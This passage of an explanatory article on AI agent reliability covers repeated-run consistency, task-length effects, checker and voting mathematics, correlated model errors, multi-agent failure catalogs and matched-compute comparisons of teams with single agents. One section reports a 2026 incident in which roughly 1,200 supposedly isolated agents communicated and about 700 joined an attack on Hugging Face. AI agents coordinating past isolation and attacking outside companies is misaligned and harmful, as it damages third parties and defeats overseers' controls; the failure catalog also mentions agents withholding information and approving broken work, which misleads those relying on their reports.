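Faulty tasks distort these measures too. Almost every agent looked less predictable before the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

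Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, relied on a model to judge violations, and chose measures that other researchers might reasonably choose differently. They also set the temperature to zero, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best results. The study included only 26 airline tasks, so even solving all of them would support a claim of only about 89% reliability on similar tasks, however many times the agent repeated them.

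### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether an agent's inconsistency on OSWorld comes from randomness, unclear instructions or choosing a different plan each time.

Removing the randomness in how three smaller open models choose their words did not make all three much more reliable, which suggests that this randomness was not the main cause of their inconsistency. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another. The computer doesn't behave identically every time, and a small difference on the screen can lead even a deterministic agent to act differently.

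The researchers then tested three stronger models. Every row of the table after the first shows the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen between runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
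| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The first two rows show that failures cluster on certain tasks. GPT-5 solved 45.4% of tasks three times in a row, but it would have solved only 19% if its chance of success had been 57.6% on every task.

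Clearer instructions helped all three models, GPT-5 the most. When an instruction has several reasonable meanings, an agent may choose one in the first run and another in the second, though only one of them passes. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from unclear tasks, such as a build task that doesn't name the branch. Rewriting the task is much easier than finding a better model.

Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi, but Claude did worse after the first round of planning and roughly recovered after the second. The researchers think this may be because Claude tends to solve tasks with code, and the model that reviewed its runs had trouble detecting changes that didn't appear on the screen.

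Most of these improvements relied on information that an agent wouldn't have at work. The researchers used the grading code to write the clearer instructions, the simulated user drew on the grading to tell the agent what was wrong, and the plans relied on knowing which earlier runs had really passed. Runs with that kind of feedback show where the unreliability comes from, but they don't measure how reliable the agents would be unassisted.

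### Reliability on longer tasks

An agent that is reliable on short tasks may not be reliable on long ones. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, divided into four groups by how long a person would need to complete them. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds. The table shows success rates with the simpler scaffold, for all ten models and for three of them.

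| Human time | All ten models | GLM-4.5 Air | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 94.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 89.9% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 78.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 34.3% |

The models' ranking on short tasks predicted their ranking on long ones poorly. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest. A developer should therefore test an agent on tasks as long as those it will be given.

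The kind of work mattered even more than its length. With partial credit, the average score for editing code fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for processing documents fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A long document task may take a person nearly an hour but an agent only four to eight tool calls.

Although the paper presents these results as a study of pass^k, its tables give the average success rate of single runs. They show that longer tasks are harder for these agents, but not that the agents become less consistent. The paper also argues that greater variance on long tasks is a sign of a capable model, but this pattern follows mostly from how variance is calculated. The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, so it grows when a strong model's success rate falls from 94% to 83% and shrinks when a weak model's falls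 from 18% to 5%.

The paper's measure of "meltdowns", in which an agent loses track of what it is doing, also needs to be read with care. It is based on how varied the agent's tool calls are over five steps. The two models with the best partial scores on the longest tasks also had the most meltdowns, up to 19% of runs. But the threshold is low enough that four different tools in five steps can trigger it, so an agent that lists the files, reads one, edits it and runs the tests would be close to a meltdown by this measure. The measure would also miss an agent stuck calling the same tool forever.

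The second scaffold gave the agent a notepad to record what it learned. On the longer tasks, this scaffold helped none of the ten models and hurt six, perhaps because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context. A change that seems harmless can make an agent less reliable, so the developer should repeat the tests after changing the scaffold.

In an early trial of this study, three models on free accounts reached their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones. The missing runs inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Developers should report how many of the planned runs finished and check whether the missing ones were harder than the rest.

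### From 50% to 80% success and beyond

Few companies would leave an agent unsupervised at the 50% success rate behind METR's best-known time horizon. METR's logistic curve also gives the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Solving the curve for a success rate q gives

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For q = 0.8, the fraction is 1/4, so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

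| Success rate | Task length if β = 1 | Task length if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 6 minutes | 53 seconds |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | 3 seconds |

The 50% horizon alone is a poor guide to how long a task an agent can do reliably. Two agents with the same two-hour horizon could differ in the task length they can handle by a factor of 2.5 at 80% success and by more than 20 at 99%. The bottom rows are much less trustworthy than the top ones because they depend on the exact shape of the curve far from its middle. Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is a good reason to doubt that shape.

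For the strongest models, the 80% horizon may still be better measured than the 50% horizon. Their 50% horizons are near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in METR's original suite, while their 80% horizons are shorter and so more likely to fall where the suite has plenty of tasks.

An 80% horizon is an average across tasks, so the agent may not succeed 80% of the time on each task of that length. The same horizon could describe Agent A or Agent B. GPT-5's results near its 50% horizon were mostly all-or-nothing, which is closer to Agent B.

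### Whether better models will make these tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be tested separately even if models keep improving. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from that level and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

For a given average success rate, pass^3 is lowest when the agent is equally likely to solve every task, like Agent A, and highest when it always solves some tasks and never solves the others, like Agent B.

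| Average success | Lowest possible pass^3 | Highest possible pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% |

A developer who knows only that an agent's average score is 70% can infer very little about its consistency, whereas an average of 99% almost completely determines consistency, at least for three runs. So as agents approach perfect scores on a company's own tasks, developers will learn less and less about consistency from repeated runs beyond what they can infer from the average.

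The objection is weaker for the other dimensions. A high score under normal conditions doesn't show what happens when a user rewords the request, and an agent that succeeds on 99% of its tasks may delete a database in the remaining 1%. However, newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their chances of success more accurately, so reliability seems to improve somewhat with general ability. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, and its successors may be more reliable.

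The reliability a company needs also depends on whether someone reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being inconsistent, because a programmer reviews what they suggest. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. Consistency isn't always desirable, since an agent for brainstorming shouldn't produce the same ideas every time.

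Reliability is also harder to prove for better agents. A handful of runs can reveal that an agent with a 70% success rate is unreliable, but a developer needs 299 successes in a row to support a claim of 99% reliability. An agent that is exactly 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of passing that test, and even one that is 99.9% reliable will fail at least once in about a quarter of 299-run tests.

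## What changes when tested agents are combined

The simplest way to predict a team's reliability is to multiply the figures from its members' own tests. Suppose several agents work in sequence, each using what the previous one produced, and the job succeeds only if all of them do their part. If stage i succeeds with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, then

P(whole job succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

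Five stages at 95% give 0.95⁵, or 77%. To reach 90% overall, each of the five has to be about 97.9% reliable.

| Stages | Whole job if each stage is 95% reliable | Whole job if each stage is 99% reliable | Needed per stage for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.5% |

Supporting a claim that a single stage succeeds 97.9% of the time takes 143 runs without a failure. Testing the finished chain takes fewer runs, because 29 runs of all five stages without a failure support a claim that the chain succeeds 90% of the time. This claim requires no assumption about how the stages' failures are related. The separate tests still help to find the weak stage when the chain fails.

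The 77% figure assumes that the agents fail independently. If all five agents fail on the same jobs, such as those with unreadable scans, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If they never fail on the same job, it succeeds 75% of the time. Shared failures therefore don't hurt a plain chain, but they do a lot of damage when the developer relies on checkers or votes.

### Adding a checker

Suppose a checker inspects each stage's output and sends bad work back for one retry. If it raises no false alarms, the stage's reliability becomes

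p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × s

where p is the worker's reliability, c is the share of failures that the checker catches, and s is the chance that the retry succeeds. With p = 0.95, c = 0.8 and s = 0.95, each stage rises to 98.8% and the five-stage job to 94%. The gain shrinks or disappears when c or s is lower:

| Situation | c | s | Each stage | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | n/a | 95.0% | 77% |
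| Checker catches 80%, retry is a fresh attempt | 0.8 | 0.95 | 98.8% | 94% |
| Retry succeeds only half the time | 0.8 | 0.5 | 97.0% | 86% |
| Retry always repeats the error | 0.8 | 0 | 95.0% | 77% |
| Checker shares most of the worker's blind spots | 0.2 | 0.95 | 96.0% | 81% |
| Checker shares all of them | 0 | n/a | 95.0% | 77% |

A team has the same success rate whether the worker repeats its error on every retry or the checker misses every error the worker misses, but the second problem is much more dangerous. In the first case, the checker keeps catching the error and can stop the job and report the failure. In the second, the team can deliver a wrong result and report success.

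False alarms do less harm than one might expect. If a checker that catches 80% of failures also rejects 10% of good work, the whole job still succeeds about 92% of the time, though the team needs more retries.

Running the single agent repeatedly on the same tasks gives a rough estimate of s. Retries will often succeed if the agent's failures are random, but they don't help if it always fails the same tasks.

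### Can redundancy replace reliable parts?

One objection to testing the parts so carefully is that engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. In the classic treatment, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), von Neumann used duplicate parts and majority votes to control errors in circuits whose parts all fail occasionally. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the idea to language models, relying on redundancy and consensus instead of improving the individual agents.

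If three independent agents each do the same work correctly with probability p, a majority vote gives the right result with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.95, that is 99.3%. Five stages with a vote after each one then succeed 96% of the time, slightly more often than with the checker.

In von Neumann's circuits the voting parts can fail too. If each input to a three-way vote is wrong with probability η, and the voting part flips its result with probability ε, the new error rate is

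η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε = 1%, an error rate of 5% falls to 1.7% after one vote and levels off just above 1%. With ε = 20%, the same 5% rises to 20%, 26% and 30% over three votes and keeps climbing towards 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. Repeated voting works only if the parts are reliable enough to keep ε below one-sixth. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, determined the exact limit for a class of circuits whose parts have an odd number of inputs.

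For a team of agents, the redundancy argument holds under these conditions:

- The agents are good enough to begin with. When there are only two possible answers, a vote of three turns 95% into 99.3%, but it turns 40% into 35%.
- Their errors are close to independent.
- Their outputs are comparable. Three agents can vote on a supplier's debt, but three different repairs of a program may all be correct, which leaves no majority to count.
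- Whatever combines the outputs rarely fails. A team that has to deliver one answer can't get its failure rate below that of the final combining step.
- Correction happens along the way. Three complete five-stage chains with one vote at the end succeed 87% of the time, against 96% with a vote after every stage, for the same 15 pieces of work. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) also stresses that von Neumann's result depends on placing the correcting votes between the computing steps.
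- The agents receive the right input. If all three start from the same wrong figure, they will probably agree on a wrong answer.

### How independent the errors are

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Among the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong answer. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

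*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. The formula that discounts repeated runs of one task also applies here, so 30 answers count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent answers. The models were small, so the figure may not hold for the strongest ones.

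Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as capability rose, which is a particular problem when one model checks another. Neither study covers current models.

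In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested redundancy on a real pipeline that looks up a chemical's official hazard codes. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of 87 valid runs, and a small Qwen model failed 30 of 90. A majority vote on each code failed once in 90 runs. Voting protected the pipeline from its worst model, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have worked at least as well.

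In the same study, Tunctürk and colleagues used the three models' separate records to predict how often their combined vote would fail. Assuming the models failed independently, they calculated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2%. They estimated a range of 1.2% to 5.0% from the actual votes, so the prediction was roughly right but slightly pessimistic. Both figures come from the same runs, so the comparison is only a consistency check, and nine hand-picked substances are too few to distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's. They also calculated that a voter that failed 5% of the time would eliminate most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

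A developer can measure how much voting helps by calculating redundancy effectiveness, which *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines as the gain from voting divided by the gain that independent failures would give. For example, if three agents each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote should succeed 97.2% of the time, a gain of 7.2 points. If the vote succeeds only 92% of the time, the gain is 2 points and the effectiveness is 2 / 7.2, or 28%.

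Redundancy works well against random errors but much less well against misunderstandings that the agents share. To find out which kind of error an agent makes, developers have to run it repeatedly on many tasks, so even a team built with redundancy needs its agents tested individually.

### Failures that need more than one agent

Agents can also fail together in ways that their separate tests don't cover. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. They consider teams controlled by a single organization, so these failures don't require a hostile outsider.

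Suppose the purchasing department gives its twelve suppliers to four workers, three each, and an orchestrator writes the risk report. Here is how five such failures might look:

| Failure | Supplier report (invented) |
|---|---|
| Information lost in a handoff | A worker sees that one supplier's accounts are unaudited, but leaves this out of the summary it sends |
| Conflicting assumptions | Two workers count leases as debt and two don't, so the ranking compares different things |
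| Conformity | A worker doubts a figure, then drops the doubt because the other three accept it |
| Duplicated work | Two workers find the same lawsuit against a shared parent company, and the report counts it twice |
| Nobody verifies the whole | Every worker checks its own figures, but the report covers only eleven suppliers |

Even if every worker passed a test on reading one supplier's accounts, the report could still be wrong in all five ways. A lone agent can also forget the unaudited accounts, but it doesn't have to decide what to tell a colleague who has never seen them.

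In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, most of the agents do their jobs properly, but a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The next agents then order materials for 105,000 units, rearrange the factory and book trucks. Each of them would pass a test that gave it a correct forecast, but the company also needs to know whether any of them would question a tenfold jump in demand.

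*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In another case it describes, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. Such failures are easy to miss because faulty team runs often finish without any error message, as *MAESTRO* (2026) notes.

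### What Cemri and colleagues found

The best-known catalog of team failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Six experts started without fixed categories and read 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent frameworks. They noted every kind of failure they saw until new transcripts stopped adding any. Three of the experts then labeled transcripts independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions over three rounds. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

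The result was 14 failure modes in three categories. OpenAI's o1 model then used the definitions to label the full set of 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, which covered programming, mathematics and general tasks. The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not the chance that a run contains one.

| Category | Failure modes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing context (2.8%), disobeying the agent's role (1.5%) | 44% |
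| Misalignment between agents | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

In one transcript, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. In another, a team of agents called ChatDev wrote a chess program that didn't follow the rules of chess, and approved it because the code compiled.

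Almost two-thirds of the failures in the table's second category are agents acting against their own reasoning or drifting off the task, which a lone agent can also do. Only ignoring another agent and withholding information clearly need a second agent, and together they account for less than 3% of all failures. The table therefore doesn't show that a third of failures come from combining agents, and the dataset has no lone agents for comparison. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) adds that several modes can occur only where agents communicate, so their frequency depends on how much a particular team's agents communicate.

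The labels are also less certain than the kappa of 0.88 suggests. On expert-labeled transcripts, o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced the scheme to four categories, and its three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.62 when choosing the main one.

Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev's results without changing the model. Giving the "CEO" agent the final say, so that another agent couldn't end the discussion early, raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. They conjecture that better models alone won't eliminate these failures. Their transcripts come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the percentages will probably become outdated sooner than their list of failures.

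The scheme isn't complete, however. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that it comes from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When each agent has private information and works for a different owner, new failures appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability the job needs.

### When discussion lowers accuracy

Discussion can correct agents that are wrong, but it can also mislead agents that are right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out when the second effect is larger. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the expected change is

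change = (1 − p) × a − p × b

This is negative whenever p is above the threshold

p* = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%. Each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to the threshold, from either side:

| Accuracy before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 61% |
| 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 95% | 87% | 76% |

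In this example, wrong agents are twice as likely as right agents to change their answers, but discussion still lowers a strong team's accuracy because it has many more right agents to mislead. If agents start at 95% accuracy, discussion leaves accuracy unchanged only when wrong agents are 19 times as likely to switch to the right answer as right agents are to switch to a wrong one.

For simplicity, the model keeps a and b constant however many colleagues are right, but a wrong agent is probably easier to correct when its four colleagues are right than when they are also wrong. This makes the threshold too pessimistic for strong teams, unless their errors tend to coincide. The model also describes the average agent's accuracy, and a team's final vote can be more accurate than its average member.

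If the team runs an outside test before accepting any change of answer, and the test blocks 90% of the harmful changes and none of the helpful ones, b falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 95%.

Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the answer is right. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small open model, five debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A developer who uses agreement as a confidence signal should therefore collect the answers before the agents see each other's.

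### When separate agents don't stay separate

All of this assumes the developer knows which agents can influence each other. In July 2026, that assumption failed during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR published an investigation of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

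An event like this harms a real company and also undermines the test's statistics. The reliability formulas assume that runs are independent. If agents share information, 1,200 runs may provide only as much evidence as very few independent ones, and the scores measure an unintended team instead of single agents. Developers therefore need to verify that agents are isolated in single-agent tests too.

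### Testing the interaction

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simple simulations, realistic tests in a sealed environment, a limited pilot in real use, and full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes the organization to more possible harm than the last, and an unexpected result should halt progress until someone has explained it. The guide doesn't measure how many failures these proposals would catch. Several of them are easy to turn into bounded tests.

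A handoff test measures what gets lost between two agents. For the supplier report, the developer could choose 50 cases in which the workers found the right figures and test the ranking agent on each case twice, once with the correct figures and once with the workers' summaries. If the agent ranks 48 cases correctly from the figures and 42 from the summaries, the difference comes from how the summaries present the information.

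In a faulty-partner test, the developer replaces one agent with a program that returns plausible mistakes, such as a debt figure with a misplaced decimal point. The developer then counts how many mistakes the team catches and how many reach the final report. The test should include runs in which the program answers correctly, because otherwise a team that questions everything would get a perfect score. In other versions of the test, the program can withhold a fact, answer late or contradict an earlier message.

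Invented mistakes are often easier to spot than real ones, so they can't show whether a checker tends to miss the kinds of mistakes the worker makes. To test this, the developer can give the checker a mix of real failures and successes from the worker's single-agent tests. Collecting enough failures from a good worker takes many runs, since one that is 95% reliable needs about 800 to produce 40 failures. If the checker catches 32 of the 40, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 64% to 91%. In the five-stage example, that range corresponds to an overall success rate of 91% to 97%.

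Developers can test conformity on one agent at a time. Reid and colleagues describe tests that show an agent a question together with fabricated answers from its peers. Showing wrong peer answers to questions the agent normally gets right gives an estimate of b, and showing right peer answers to questions it normally gets wrong gives an estimate of a. The developer should vary how many peers agree, because agents in a real team will rarely be unanimous.

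Testing should start with small teams because the number of pairs that can misunderstand each other grows faster than the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, five form 10, and 20 form 190. Running the same jobs with two agents, then three, then the full team helps to show which addition caused a drop in performance. Reid and colleagues also suggest increasing the number of agents to look for tipping points, where a small increase suddenly changes how the whole group behaves. There may be a tipping point at 50 agents even if no problems appear with five.

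Failure rates measured in simulation are likely to be too low because real conditions are messier. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying them by a safety factor, so a factor of three turns a 2% failure rate into 6%. Choosing the factor means judging how realistic the simulation was. A pilot gives better evidence, but people usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the finished system, and may fix coordination problems without realizing that the agents couldn't have fixed them alone.

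## Whether a team beats one agent given the same resources

A team whose members cooperate well may still do no better than one agent with the same budget. The purchasing department's orchestrator and four workers make several times as many model calls as a lone agent going through the accounts once. That comparison is unfair because a lone agent also tends to improve when it can think longer, try again or check its work. The department needs a matched-budget baseline, which is a single-agent result obtained with the same declared resources as the team.

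### Which resources to match

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources in PACE, which is short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation:

- thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before it answers
- total tokens read and written, across all calls
- money
- time
- independent samples, meaning separate attempts at the task
- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as search engines and test programs

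Matching all six resources at once is impractical. Four workers running in parallel might use as many tokens as a single agent but finish much sooner. Developers therefore declare, before they see any results, which resources they will match, and they record the use of the others.

Under PACE, a team gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. A baseline that used no more and did at least as well rules the gain out. Anything else is undetermined. Suppose the department declares tokens as the resource to match, and its team produces an acceptable report in 70% of runs, using 1.5 million tokens per report. These are four results the single agent might get:

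| Single agent's tokens | Single agent's success | Verdict on the team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 55% | Undetermined: the team did better but used more |
| 0.5 million | 72% | Gain ruled out |
| 1.6 million | 55% | Gain over this baseline |
| 1.6 million | 72% | Undetermined: the single agent did better but used more |

The verdicts hold only if the differences are real. With 50 runs of each system, a lead of 70% to 55% could easily be luck. The department would need about 160 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, or somewhat fewer if both systems work on the same reports.

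A gain credited to the team applies only to the single-agent baseline tested, because one agent can use extra tokens in several ways. It can work longer, revise its draft, or make three attempts and choose one. Raising the agent's limit may not be enough, since it can stop early. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. The department should try at least two ways of spending the budget before it concludes that one agent can't do the job.

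Both systems should also have the same tools. In one comparison that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, a team scored 96.5% and a single agent scored 57.0%, but the two had different tools. If the team can run a program that checks the report's totals, the single agent should have it too.

Trying many designs and reporting only the winner can also create a false gain. In a simulation of 20 team layouts with no real advantage, failing to account for this search led to a false gain 24.6% of the time. A fairer procedure reduced that to 2.0%. A department that tries 20 layouts should test the best one again on new reports.

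### Debate against voting

Debate is the easiest kind of teamwork to compare with a single model. Several copies of the model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The obvious alternative is for the same model to answer several times separately and take a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

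Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of one sample's tokens that belongs to the answer instead of the prompt. The first term counts the KT answers that the agents write. The second adds the cost of reading, since every agent reads K − 1 messages in each round after the first. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5,

k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20

A vote over five separate answers uses about a quarter as many tokens as a two-round debate among five agents. With a third round, the debate uses as many tokens as 35 separate answers, or 52.5 if the agents reread the whole discussion each time. A two-round debate among ten agents uses as many tokens as 65 separate answers.

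Choi, Zhu and Li compared the two methods in *Debate or Vote* (2025). These are their averages over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports them:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.670 |
| Vote of five separate answers | 0.747 |
| Debate among five agents | 0.715 |

Voting adds nearly 8 percentage points and the discussion then loses about 3, so debate ends up 4.5 points above the first row. Comparing only the first and last rows would hide that loss. The vote used the debaters' own first answers, so it could not have used more tokens than the debate, and its higher score rules out an average gain from the discussion. Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 pairs, but it also used more tokens, so PACE leaves those six undetermined.

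Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers scored about 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so debate could still have a small benefit. Voting on the debaters' first answers would have saved 78% of the tokens with no clear loss of accuracy.

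For work where a vote can't settle the answer, such as supplier reports, PACE suggests comparing the team with several separate attempts followed by one model call that reads them all and chooses or combines them. This baseline is technically a very small team, since one call reads the output of others, so the comparison tests whether a more elaborate team is worth building.

### What nine studies found

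Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also applied the crediting rule to the published results of nine studies, covering 516 team configurations. In 356 (69%), the team did no better than a baseline that used no more of the declared resources than the team. Only 51 received credit for a gain, and 109 were undetermined.

In 123 of the studies' comparisons, a team beat a single model that had one attempt, and results were also available for a single model with several attempts. The team's lead disappeared or reversed in 53 of these when the single model had several attempts. Only 15 of those 53 leads had been clearly distinguishable from noise when the model had one attempt.

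On average, teams scored 5.1 points below the baselines with repeated samples and 1.2 points below those with a matched resource. These averages describe nine chosen studies, not teams in general. Six of the nine were skeptical audits, and one of those, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) by Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that in a new study where the baseline scored 50%, the average team could plausibly score from about 37% to 53%.

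The audit contains very little evidence about agents that act in an environment. Only the study by Kim and colleagues clearly tests such agents, and it contributes 18 configurations, or 3.5% of the total. The other eight studies deal mainly with debate, voting and other ways of reasoning about a question. They are good evidence against having five copies of a model discuss a multiple-choice test for three rounds, but much weaker evidence about having five agents search a company's files.

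### Equal thinking and equal cost

Three of the nine studies are from 2026 and focus particularly on computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal thinking budgets on questions that require combining several facts. Teams did no better in 64 of 96 comparisons. But the average difference was only 0.7 points, and half of the comparisons involved a method where one model repeatedly refines its own work. Without those, teams were ahead by 0.2 points, practically a draw.

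The result also depends on the size of the thinking budget. In the audit, teams were 7.7 points ahead when models had only 100 tokens for reasoning, but 1.2 to 3.5 points behind at 500 tokens or more. One explanation is that a model that has to stop after a few sentences gains a lot when other agents add a few more, while a model with a larger budget doesn't need them. Even with equal thinking budgets, teams use more tokens overall because their members also read each other's messages.

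In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded each system's cost but did not equalize costs. On average, teams scored 0.7 points below a single pass and 4.1 points below a vote of five. In 51 of 105 comparisons, the baseline was the better choice on accuracy and cost together. The 4.1-point gap may be somewhat overstated because the study used the best available baseline result in each case.

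Wunderlich and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to teams in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They plotted accuracy against computation for many settings, and teams scored about 2 points higher than single agents at comparable computation. This lead rests on only two configurations in the audit, neither matched question by question, so PACE counts both as undetermined.

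| Study | What it held equal | Average difference for teams | No gain / gain / undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi, Zhu and Li | Number of agents and votes | −3.1 points | 8 / 0 / 6 |
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | −0.7 points | 64 / 32 / 0 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Nothing, but recorded cost | −4.1 points | 75 / 7 / 25 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Computation, roughly | +2.0 points | 0 / 0 / 2 |
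| Kim and colleagues | Limits on steps, as PACE classifies it | −4.2 points | 13 / 5 / 0 |

### The largest comparison of working agents

Kim and colleagues provide most of the evidence about agents that use tools. The first version of their study covered 180 configurations across four benchmarks, and the latest covers 260 across six. Each configuration combines a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements: a single agent, independent workers, peers, an orchestrator with workers, or a hybrid. The teams usually had three workers. A journal version by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

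The next table orders the benchmarks by how well single agents did, averaged over the models. The changes are relative, so a 6% gain on WorkBench is about 3.5 percentage points.

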